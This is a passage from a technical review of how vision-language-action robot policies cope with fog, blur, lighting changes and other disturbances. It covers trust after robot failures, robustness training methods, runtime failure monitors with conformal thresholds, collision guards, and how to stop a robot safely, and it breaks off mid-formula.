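Intermittent failures also make promises risky, because a robot that promises to do better after failing in fog will probably break that promise in the next fog. *Robot Broken Promise?* found that a broken promise lowered trust more than a general apology did. Explaining that fog caused the failure would be more accurate and might also protect trust, since *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation. But if people accept fog as an excuse and still send the robot out in it, their trust is no better calibrated. Timing may help, since *When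 should a robot apologize?* found that a delayed attempt to repair trust worked better than an early one. The best time to mention last week's failure may therefore be when fog is forming again.

### What short experiments leave open

Most of this evidence comes from brief encounters in which little was at stake. Participants in Violette and colleagues' study watched three videos and could lose a few dollars, and Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment took about an hour on a computer. Neither study can show how trust develops over months in a home, where someone may stop watching a robot that has worked a thousand times. Workers may have no choice about using a robot, in which case their reliance on it would be weak evidence of trust. Robert suggests that workers who distrust a robot may try to bypass it, which could hurt their performance.

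The failures in such experiments are usually scripted. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* notes that scripting makes reactions easier to study but leaves out the unpredictability of real encounters. Experiments involving a lost bet or a slow delivery also don't measure how people feel about a robot that has hit them.

There is even less evidence on robots driven by foundation models. Violette and colleagues chose kinds of failure that also occur in VLAs, but a person was steering the arm in their videos. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review, calls unreliability a major barrier to trust, but its examples are mostly about conversation. In one example, older adults in Sweden talked with a robot running GPT-3.5 that interrupted them, repeated itself and gave outdated information. These failures involved no physical contact,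 so they may affect trust differently from an arm knocking over a cup of hot tea.

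## Can training make policies more robust?

Training can make a policy much more robust to the kinds of disturbance it was trained on, but usually helps far less with other kinds. It can also make a policy worse. One common method taught a robot to ignore colour, so it chose between a red ball and a blue one more or less at random.

### Adding disturbed images to the demonstrations

The simplest method is to train the policy on demonstrations from many conditions. Fei and colleagues did this for LIBERO-Plus without having people record new ones. They replayed the movements from LIBERO's original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the rollouts that still succeeded. A new lamp or wall texture doesn't change the path the arm has to take, so the old movements are still the right ones to imitate. The replays yielded more than 20,000 rollouts with changed light, backgrounds, viewpoints,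 image noise or instruction wording, or with distracting objects on the table.

They then fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on these rollouts, starting from the version trained on all four LIBERO task groups together. The table shows its success rates on LIBERO-Plus in per cent.

| Disturbance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
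| New starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Total | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Moved cameras account for about half of the total gain. Lighting contributes little because the policy already handled the benchmark's lighting changes well.

The test used different textures and noise settings from training, and its camera angles were 5° away from the training angles, but six of the seven kinds of disturbance occurred in both. The 92.8% therefore shows that a policy can learn to work from many viewpoints around a table, but not that it would work from any viewpoint.

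Policies can also score high without disturbed training data. The higher of π0.5's two reported totals, 85.7%, came without it, and *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 83.9% for VLANeXt, whose developers tried many designs and kept the one that did best on this benchmark. Larger models can help too. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares versions of one model with small, medium and large vision and language parts. The version with both parts small never succeeded under noise. A large language part raised the success rate to 39.5%, while a large vision part raised it only to 5.9%, which is surprising because noise affects only the images.

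### Training on the most harmful disturbance

Guo and colleagues added random disturbances to π0's training, but this did not improve its overall robustness. Its average success rate across their 17 disturbances was 61.8%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary π0. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 54.5%, but success with confusingly worded instructions fell from 79.2% to 56.7%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to a few easy disturbances.

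Their own method, RobustVLA, looks for the disturbance that currently does the most harm. It also trains the policy against small errors in its movements. π0 produces an action chunk by gradually refining random numbers, and it learns this from mixtures of the two. If $A$ is a recorded chunk, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture is $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and the observation $o$, and has to predict the difference between the noise and the recorded chunk:

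$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o)-(\epsilon-A)\big\rVert^2$$

Guo and colleagues add a term in which a disturbance $\omega$ changes the observation but the target stays the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\omega(o))-(\epsilon-A)\big\rVert^2$$

Training now penalizes the policy if speckle or a reworded instruction makes it deviate from the recorded movement. On top of $\omega$, the training software searches for the most damaging pixel change of at most 8 levels out of 255.

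Another term covers errors in movement. It shifts the recorded chunk by a small error $\delta$, chosen to make the policy's prediction as wrong as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.03}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(\hat A^\tau,o)-(\epsilon-A-\delta)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \hat A^\tau=\tau(A+\delta)+(1-\tau)\epsilon$$

The limit of 0.03 is 1.5% of the range of a movement command. Training minimises the sum of the three losses, with equal weights.

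To choose $\omega$, Guo and colleagues borrow a rule for gamblers who face several slot machines and don't know which one pays best. At each training step the software picks the disturbance

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\left[\,r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}\,\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the amount by which disturbance $i$ raises the loss above its undisturbed value (after rescaling), $n$ is the number of choices so far, and $n_i$ is how often the software has already picked $i$. The square root is a bonus for neglected disturbances. With $\alpha=1$, after 100 choices it is 0.30 for a disturbance picked 50 times and 1.52 for one picked twice. Training therefore concentrates on whatever currently hurts most but keeps checking the rest.

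The table shows success rates on LIBERO in per cent. BYOVLA is a method that edits the image instead of retraining the policy.

| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with BYOVLA | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 43.1 | 93.8 |
| Heavy grain | 51.4 | 58.7 | 93.8 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 70.4 | 92.7 |
| Changed colours | 61.7 | 54.2 | 69.5 |
| Changed lighting | 94.3 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
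| Constant error in movements | 23.0 | 21.2 | 42.3 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 76.6 |

The headline gain of 12.6 points is over BYOVLA, and the gain over ordinary π0 is 14.0 points. The selection rule matters a good deal, since average success fell to 69.3% without it. The average fell to 64.8% without the disturbed observations and to 71.7% without the movement errors.

Almost half of the gain over π0 comes from the tests with dead pixels and grain, both of which were extreme. The dead-pixel test turned about a tenth of all pixels black or white, far more than a working camera would have. Changed lighting hardly affected π0 to begin with. The average gain would probably be smaller in a home or warehouse, where dim rooms and moved cameras are more common than widespread dead pixels.

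#### On a real arm

Guo and colleagues also trained policies for four tasks on a Fairino FR5 arm, with 25 demonstrations per task. Without disturbances, every method succeeded every time. They then added a neon light and unrelated objects, disturbed the motor calibration and communication, passed spoken instructions through a speech recogniser, and corrupted the camera images digitally. Under these disturbances, their method's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

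Part of that lead reflects how few demonstrations π0 had. On one task, its success rate under disturbance rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60.0% with 50 and 65.0% with 100. The robust version scored 92.5%, 92.5% and 95.0% with the same numbers of demonstrations. More ordinary data helped, but π0 with 100 demonstrations still succeeded less often than the robust version with 25.

The baseline policies sometimes failed when a shadow changed the apparent depth and the arm moved straight down towards the table. The robust policy's higher success rate suggests that it failed this way less often, but Guo and colleagues did not report force or contact. They also avoided physically pushing the real arm because this could have damaged it.

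### Editing the image instead of the policy

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) describes BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA", which leaves the policy unchanged and edits the images it receives while the robot is running. The software identifies parts of the image that don't matter for the task and checks which of them affect the policy's output. It then uses image-editing tools to alter those parts as little as possible, for example by painting over a distracting object. On real robots, distracting objects and backgrounds lowered success by up to 40%, but with BYOVLA the policies performed nearly as well as in a clean scene.

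BYOVLA helps much less with the disturbances that Guo and colleagues tested. Across six kinds of image corruption, it raised π0's success rate by an average of 4.0 points, but lowered it for two of them. These corruptions aren't quite a fair test of a method designed for clutter, because grain and colour shifts also affect the object the robot is reaching for, which BYOVLA can't paint over. With unrelated objects in the scene, π0 already succeeded 93.1% of the time without BYOVLA, so there was little room for improvement.

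The editing is slow because it needs several extra passes through the policy and calls to other large models. Guo and colleagues measured about 11 seconds of computing per rollout for their own method, and BYOVLA needed 50.6 times as much, or more than nine minutes. The editing could also put people near the robot at risk. A hand on the table is irrelevant to picking up a carrot, so software that removes irrelevant things from the image could in principle remove the hand, though neither paper tested this.

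*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) presents a network that removes grain, dead pixels and lens dirt from camera images before they reach the policy. The network kept success rates close to normal on LIBERO and Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks, even under severe corruption. It can only estimate details that the camera did not record, as is also true of methods that rebuild foggy images with depth and infrared sensors.

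### Disturbed data first, clean data last

A policy needs to notice small details in a clean image but ignore them in a corrupted one. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that training on clean and corrupted data together pulls the network in conflicting directions, so they separate the two. The policy trains first on disturbed instructions and then on disturbed images, both of increasing severity, and finally on clean demonstrations alone. The imitation objective stays the same throughout.

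Training in separate stages helped OpenVLA much more with disturbed instructions than with disturbed images. For the kinds of disturbance that occurred in training, success rose from 47.1% to 68.1% with disturbed instructions, but only from 47.0% to 51.3% with disturbed images. OpenVLA reached 51.1% on the same images when trained on a mixture of clean and disturbed data, so the separate stages made almost no difference for images.

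Xie and colleagues also compared their results on π0 with those of Guo and colleagues, and each policy seems to do best under the conditions its developers emphasised. STRONG-VLA scored 93.3% with changed colours, against 69.5% for Guo and colleagues' method, but 81.3% with heavy grain, against 93.8%. Xie and colleagues attribute their lower score with grain to the stronger noise that Guo and colleagues used in training. The gap under heavy grain was larger on OpenVLA, where STRONG-VLA scored 1.0% and the other method 60.9%.

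Xie and colleagues ran two tasks on a real AIRBOT arm, with ten trials per task in each condition. With changed colours, rotated images or changing noise, successes rose from 29 to 42 out of 60 trials. In undisturbed trials, they fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, which could easily be chance.

### Practice with rewards

Hongyin Zhang and colleagues, whose method is also called RobustVLA, use reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward for each completed task, to fine-tune a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. They disturb the images and movements during practice and add two penalties to the usual loss:

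$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\lVert\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\rVert^2,\,G\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\theta^-}(s)\rVert^2$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ comes from a standard algorithm that makes rewarded movements more likely. The term with $\alpha$ is large if a slight change in the observation $s$ would greatly change the probability of a movement $a$, and $G$ caps it. The term with $\beta$ discourages sudden jumps by comparing the policy's average movement $\mu_\theta$ with that of the policy before the latest update, $\mu_{\theta^-}$. One version of the method also strengthens the disturbances as the policy succeeds more often and weakens them when it fails more often.

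With disturbed images, the new method had an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 80.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, which has no such practice, and 80.8% for RIPT-VLA, which practises for rewards without the penalties. The gain is larger when the image is rotated and the movements are noisy at the same time. In that test, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.5%, RIPT-VLA 78.2% and the best version of the new method 82.1%. Most of that improvement comes from practice itself, perhaps because a robot that practises can correct its own mistakes.

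*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated pick-and-place tasks. Reinforcement learning was better than imitation learning at carrying out movements and connecting instructions with objects, but the two were equally robust to visual disturbances. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help a policy recover from the effects of a bad image more than it helps the policy interpret the image.

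### When a policy learns to ignore colour

All these methods assume that the disturbance does not change the correct movement. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found what happens when that assumption is wrong. They prepared a policy for disruptive lighting with colour augmentation, a common technique that randomly changes the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images. On LIBERO this seemed to work very well, and the policy succeeded about as often under disruptive lighting as in normal light.

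They then tested the policies on grey images. On LIBERO's "object" tasks, SmolVLA without augmentation fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. The augmented version scored 89.8% on colour images and 90.5% on grey ones, so it had stopped using colour. LIBERO rarely requires a robot to tell apart objects that differ only in colour, so its success rates did not reveal the problem.

In a task such as "pick up the red ball", random hue shifts make the ball look blue or green in many training images, but the instruction stays the same. Colour then doesn't help predict the correct movement, so the network learns to ignore it.

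Watanabe and colleagues tested this on a real SO-101 arm with red and blue balls of the same shape. They also trained a version with ChromaGuard, their alternative, which changes everything except hue. The table gives SmolVLA's success rates in per cent, from 80 trials per condition for the colour task and 40 for a task in which colour didn't matter.

| Training | Colour task, normal light | Colour task, disruptive light | Other task, disruptive light |
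|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 78.8 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| All properties changed | 48.8 | 37.5 | 67.5 |
| Hue left unchanged | 95.0 | 88.8 | 67.5 |

The 48.8% success rate is 39 successes in 80 trials. About 37 of the 41 failures (90%) involved the wrong ball. The arm grasped a ball nearly every time, but its choice of colour was no better than a coin toss. If the task had been to hand someone a particular medicine bottle, smoothly handing over the wrong one would have been worse than an obvious fumble.

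Leaving hue unchanged removed the problem for SmolVLA, including on a harder task with red and pink objects, where it scored 82.5% in normal light. It helped π0.5 much less. Success on the red and blue balls went from 47.5% to 51.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of π0.5's failures already involved the wrong colour before any augmentation. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's original training caused these failures, in which case a better choice of augmentation can't fix them.

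The same mistake could affect how a policy responds to people. Guo and colleagues train policies to move consistently when unrelated objects appear, which is right for a stray cup. If training also treats a hand as an unrelated object, the policy may learn to keep moving when one appears. None of these experiments included people, so this is only a possibility. A developer can reduce the risk by including demonstrations in which the arm stops when a hand appears.

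### Do the gains carry over to new disturbances?

The evidence is mostly discouraging for kinds of disturbance that were absent from training. Fei and colleagues left new starting poses out of their training data, and the success rate from those poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Replaying old movements can't teach a robot to handle a new starting pose, because the same movements would miss the object. The model in *PLaW-VLA*, which learned to predict how the scene changes, scored 73.5% on new starting poses without training on any disturbed data, so changing how a model learns can apparently help more than adding altered images.

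Guo and colleagues say that their policy had not been exposed to external force in training. Under repeated 200-newton pushes in simulation, the success rate rose from 37.1% to 40.8%. The gain is small, but a push that strong would move a light arm however its policy was trained.

Xie and colleagues withheld four kinds of time-varying image noise from training. OpenVLA's success rate under these kinds of noise was 68.56% before the training and 68.63% after it. The training did include similar, unchanging noise, but success under that noise had risen by only about two points, so there was little gain to carry over. Success under unfamiliar disturbances of the instruction rose from 44.9% to 55.8%, so language robustness did transfer. Training with one camera blacked out gave partial protection when the same camera froze, but none when the other camera failed.

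*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) reports the best results in unfamiliar conditions. Its method adds objectives to reinforcement learning that teach a policy which visual changes to ignore and which to respond to. The tests used table textures, lighting, object positions and clutter not seen in training. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, average success rose from 77.9% to 87.0% for OpenVLA and from 46.3% to 62.9% for π0.5. These gains are larger than most, but they apply to changes in the scene rather than to camera problems such as a blurred lens.

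For now, a developer should assume that training protects a robot only against the kinds of disturbance it included, at roughly the same strengths. Any other kind or strength of disturbance in the operating domain needs its own data and test.

#### Adapting during the task

Another approach is to let the policy adjust when something unexpected happens. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of an action chunk that the robot normally throws away. Suppose the policy predicts six movements and the robot carries out three before the next image arrives. The new prediction overlaps with the three leftover movements. If the image has just become blurred, the leftover movements are probably better because they were predicted from the last clear image. In 1,000 such moments, the leftover movements differed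 from what the policy would have predicted with a clear view by about half as much as the predictions from the corrupted images did.

The method, called SALT, starts when the image changes more than it does in normal operation. It then slightly retrains a small part of the policy to bring the policy's new prediction closer to the leftovers. The adjusted policy predicts the next chunk, and the process repeats for the rest of the rollout. SALT works without anyone specifying the type of disturbance.

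Lee and colleagues tested SALT on long LIBERO tasks with severe blur, fog or distortion in both cameras. SALT raised the success rate from 43.9% to 53.2% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 66.0% for GR00T N1.7. When they instead used the policy's prediction from a clear image as the target, which is impossible in practice, SmolVLA reached 56.9%, so the leftovers are nearly as good a target as the ideal one. On a real SO-101 with the lights off or a camera covered, SALT raised the average score for progress through the task from 0.51 to 0.62 out of 1.

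These gains are modest, and the robot still failed in over a third of the disturbed simulated rollouts. The method also relies on the plan from before the disturbance still being good. It probably is if fog drifts past the lens. But if the view has changed because someone has reached across the table, SALT would pull the arm back towards a plan made before the person was there.

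## Can a robot tell that it can no longer see well enough, and stop safely?

A VLA normally keeps moving regardless of what its cameras show, so something else has to stop it. A runtime monitor is a separate system that checks a robot as it operates and can slow it, stop it or call a person. It can check whether the camera works, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the task is going wrong. These checks can disagree, because a working camera can produce an image unlike the training data, and the policy may still succeed with it.

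Simple camera faults are easy to detect. Monitors also detect many task failures, but often only after the failure has begun. They can also raise many more false alarms when conditions change.

### Checking the camera

A black image is easy to recognise. A frozen one is too, because noise means that a live camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice. Blur lowers the measured sharpness, but so does a blank wall, so software has to compare the sharpness with what that camera normally delivers.

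More elaborate monitors can miss such faults. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, froze the camera images in ten rollouts of a surgical robot. Their detector caught nine of the ten from the wrist camera, while none of the eight alternatives caught more than three. A frozen image shows nothing unusual to a detector that judges images one at a time. Their detector learns how the image should change after a given movement, so it can flag an image that stays the same while the arm moves. Without information about the movements, it caught only two. Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for a frozen camera.

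None of these simple checks would reliably catch a raindrop on the lens or a patch of glare, because the rest of the image is sharp and changes normally.

### Unfamiliar images and failed tasks

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) trained a classifier that uses OpenVLA's internal features to recognise unfamiliar inputs before the robot first moves. It flagged 84.6% of 1,400 inputs with LIBERO-Plus perturbations and 6.2% of 500 normal ones. It caught every moved camera and 89% of noisy images, but only 72.5% of lighting changes.

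The robot succeeded in 580 of the 1,184 perturbed rollouts that the classifier flagged as unfamiliar. Refusing to start in those cases would have prevented almost as many successes as failures.

The classifier had also trained on the same seven kinds of perturbation. Its AUROC was 95%, compared with 82% for a simpler method that only measures the distance from normal inputs. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The simpler method's figure is probably more realistic for a disturbance that nobody anticipated.

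### Detecting failure from features and actions

Failure detectors try to predict directly whether the robot will fail at its task. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. At every step, the network computes a failure score from the features in a VLA's last layer. On simulated tasks absent from its training, its average AUROC was 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative, and it added less than a millisecond of computing per step. The AUROC figures use the highest score in the whole rollout, however, so they include evidence from after the robot had already failed.

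Another signal is the spread of the predicted actions. If a policy produces very different movements for the same image, its training probably didn't teach it what to do in that situation. FIPER, from 2025, combines a measure of this spread with a check for unfamiliar images. FAIL-Detect, also from 2025, needs only successful rollouts and treats a departure from them as a warning.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make small random changes to a VLA's weights instead. They run the original and four altered copies on the same image and measure how much the predicted movements differ:

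$$u_t=\frac{1}{Hd}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_k\big[a^{(k)}_{t+h,j}\big]$$

Here $a^{(k)}_{t+h,j}$ is component $j$ of the movement that copy $k$ predicts for step $t+h$, $H$ is the length of the action chunk, and $d$ is the number of components. Over 12 groups of altered LIBERO tasks, the altered copies had an average AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 84.3% for FIPER's action measure and 73.6% for a detector of unfamiliar images. On a real arm that had to pick up a cup of a new colour, the detector of unfamiliar images did better than the altered copies, with 94.8% against 86.2%, so the best signal depends on the task.

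Predicted actions can agree with each other and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues covered the camera images with simulated drops of blood in 40 rollouts, the closest test here to a dirty lens. FIPER's action measure caught 6 of them, while Huang and colleagues' own detector and one adapted from FAIL-Detect caught all 40. The next table gives their results for 320 failed rollouts, covering 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful ones. Detectors that use images had the wrist camera's view.

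| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without movement commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Image score adapted from FAIL-Detect | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Image score adapted from FIPER | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Action score adapted from FIPER | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| General vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to FIPER, which normally uses its two scores together. The robot ran ACT, a small imitation-learning policy trained separately for each of four tasks, so a VLA doing many different tasks would probably be harder to monitor. The camera view also matters, since Huang and colleagues' detector caught only 46.2% of failures when it used the fixed camera.

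*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines both kinds of signal for VLAs. It measures how far the model's internal features are from those in the fine-tuning data and checks whether overlapping action chunks agree.

### From a score to an alarm

A detector can be good at telling which moments are closer to failure and still warn too often. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. Their detector separated the last steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 97.2%, though on tasks and starting positions it had trained on. With a clear view, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy often fails even with a clear view. But Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 5% of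 all steps exceeded it, and a rollout has hundreds of steps.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting before it raises one. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that waiting helps because many false alarms are temporary. Within the first 60 movements, their risk score crossed the threshold at least once in 83.5% of failures, but also in 50.7% of successes. At the 60th movement, it was above the threshold in 70.7% of failures and 12.5% of successes.

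#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold for a whole rollout. An engineer collects $N$ successful rollouts, records the highest failure score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of false alarms, the threshold is the peak at position

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine successful rollouts peaked at 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.48, and the owner accepts false alarms in 20% of successful rollouts. Then $k=\lceil 10\times0.8\rceil=8$, and the threshold is 0.41. If the next successful rollout takes place under the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.41 only in the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 20%.

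For a 5% rate, the engineer needs at least 19 successful rollouts. Huang and colleagues used 19 for each task and set their threshold at the highest of the 19 peaks.

*SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026) use a threshold that changes during the rollout, because normal scores change as a task progresses. Lee and Har use a constant threshold, because a robot in unfamiliar conditions may reach each stage of the task earlier or later than usual.

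*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration rollouts. With 19 rollouts and the highest peak as the threshold, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%.

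#### How often an alarm is right

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) present VLA-TUG, a method that chooses a failure monitor's threshold to meet two targets, one for false alarms and one for failures detected in time. If no threshold meets both, VLA-TUG returns none, so engineers learn before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test set-ups, depending on the targets.

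With both rates, one can calculate how often an alarm is right. If the robot fails in a share $\pi$ of its rollouts, and the monitor detects a share $\beta$ of the failures and raises false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of the successes, then

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failed rollouts ($\beta=90\%$) and 5% of successful ones ($\alpha=5\%$). If half of all rollouts fail, as in some test sets, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% of rollouts fail, 49% are correct. As a robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of its alarms are false, which makes it easier for its owner to start ignoring them.

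### Why the guarantee can fail in different light or weather

Conformal prediction assumes the new rollout comes from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. Suppose fog raises every score in the example by 0.10, even though the robot still succeeds. Four of the nine peaks would then exceed 0.41, so the false-alarm rate would be about 44% instead of 20%. A disturbance could also lower the scores, and the monitor would then miss failures.

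Tests under changed conditions confirm the problem. In Podolinsky and colleagues' comparison, the usual conformal threshold stayed within its false-alarm target in at most 21% of set-ups when the tasks were absent from calibration. VLA-TUG did so in 40% to 86% of the set-ups for which it returned a threshold. Lee and Har set their thresholds on standard LIBERO and applied them to altered scenes. They scored each method by averaging the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. Two detectors of unfamiliar images scored 57% and 63%, and the method that uses altered copies scored 76%. Both tests changed tasks, objects or backgrounds but did not use real fog or darkness.

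Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added rollouts with clutter, new backgrounds and reworded instructions to the training and calibration of a SAFE detector. They then tested it on a real arm under stronger changes, including different lighting. For the policy π0, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are right, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. For π0-FAST, the new detector scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee still doesn't hold under arbitrary changes.

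An operator could instead calibrate a separate threshold for each condition in the operating domain. This requires successful rollouts in each condition, and a robot that succeeds 20% of the time in fog would need about 95 attempts to produce 19 successes. The monitor would also have to detect which condition the robot is in.

### How early the warning comes

Huang and colleagues' detector raised its alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels about 20 centimetres in that time. The alarm may come early enough to save a dropped needle, but not to keep the arm from hitting a hand 10 centimetres away.

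Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes no later than the first obvious mistake. To make early alarms more likely, they train their detector only on the part of a failed rollout before that mistake, so that it doesn't learn what a robot looks like after it has failed. They report the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score roughly 20%.

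| Test | VLA-TUG | SAFE (LSTM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Real robot, new task | 25.8% | 25.1% |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of familiar elements | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 39.0% | 30.1% |

On a new task with a real robot, both detectors were only slightly better than chance at warning in time. The tests also didn't measure whether a person was close to the robot. A robot smoothly carrying a cup towards someone its policy hasn't detected may get a low failure score until it hits them. Protecting people therefore requires certified protective sensors that work independently of the policy.

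### A guard that ignores the policy

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested navigation safety, though only in simulation. In their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, software agents follow written directions through scanned buildings. In the usual setting, an agent that hits a wall slides along it and continues. Across the six agents tested, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included at least one collision. When walls stopped the agents instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

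Pham and colleagues then compared signals that might predict a collision within the next three movements.

| Signal | AUROC over the six agents |
|---|---|
| Recent movement | 86–98% |
| Clearance measured by depth cameras | 76–83% |
| The policy's own scores | 30–67% |

The movement signal records where a forward step has already failed, so it predicts repeated collisions almost perfectly but can't predict the first one. Depth can predict the first one, and it still scored 71–85% at positions where the agent had not yet got stuck, compared with 48–65% for the policy's own scores.

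Their guard uses both signals and needs no training. Before each forward step, it calculates the clearance the agent would have afterwards. If that is below 5 centimetres, or the same step has already failed there, the guard blocks the step. It then looks for the smallest turn, up to 90 degrees either way, that leads to a clear path. It moves the agent one step along that path and returns control to the policy. After blocking three steps in a row because of the depth signal, the guard lets the next ones through to avoid trapping the agent.

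When agents could slide along obstacles, the guard raised the share of runs that succeeded without a collision by 4.1 to 12.4 points across the four agents tested, while overall success barely changed. The best agent, ETP-R1, went from 37.7% to 50.1%, but another 14% of its runs succeeded but included a collision. When obstacles stopped the agent, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the colliding steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points, mostly by freeing agents that had got stuck.

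The buildings contained no moving people, and the depth images came from a simulated ring of twelve cameras. A real depth camera may miss a glass door. It may also detect a false obstacle in fog, so weather can affect the guard even though the policy's mistakes don't. Even in simulation, about half or more of the remaining collisions happened during the guard's escape steps, at boundaries that the depth images didn't show.

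### Slow down, hold still, retreat or ask

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the robot has something safer to do. Slowing down is a good response to a weak or uncertain warning, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay. It also reduces the energy of any collision, and halving the speed cuts that energy to a quarter.

Holding still is usually right for an arm in free space, but not for one that is already pressing on something. An arm that holds its commanded position keeps pressing with the same force, so it will not release a trapped hand. In that case, the controller should relax the arm or move it away.

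An arm can retreat without its camera by using its joint readings to retrace its last movements. That path was clear a moment ago, but someone may have stepped into it since, so the retreat should be slow. Asking a person for help works if the robot can wait safely, but it is unlikely to prevent a collision half a second away. A remote operator who relies on the same foggy camera may also have no clearer view than the robot.

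Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, so the robot can choose whether to stop, try again or hand over to a person. In their demonstrations, they paused the robot after an alarm, nudged the arm towards the target and let the policy resume. They did not measure how often this works.

#### When stopping is dangerous

A sudden stop can spill or drop a load. The surface of a liquid tilts by about $\arctan(a/g)$ when its container slows at rate $a$. If a robot carrying soup brakes from 1 metre a second to zero in 0.2 seconds, the surface tilts by 27 degrees, which raises the level at the edge of a cup 8 centimetres wide by 2 centimetres. If the robot takes a full second to stop, the tilt is only 6 degrees, but it travels 50 centimetres instead of 10. Cutting the power can be worse than either stop if the gripper needs power to hold its load.

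A robot on two legs can fall if it loses power, and it often can't stop in mid-stride either. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot whose centre of mass is at height $h$ and moves forward at speed $v$ can come to rest only if it puts a foot about

$$x=v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

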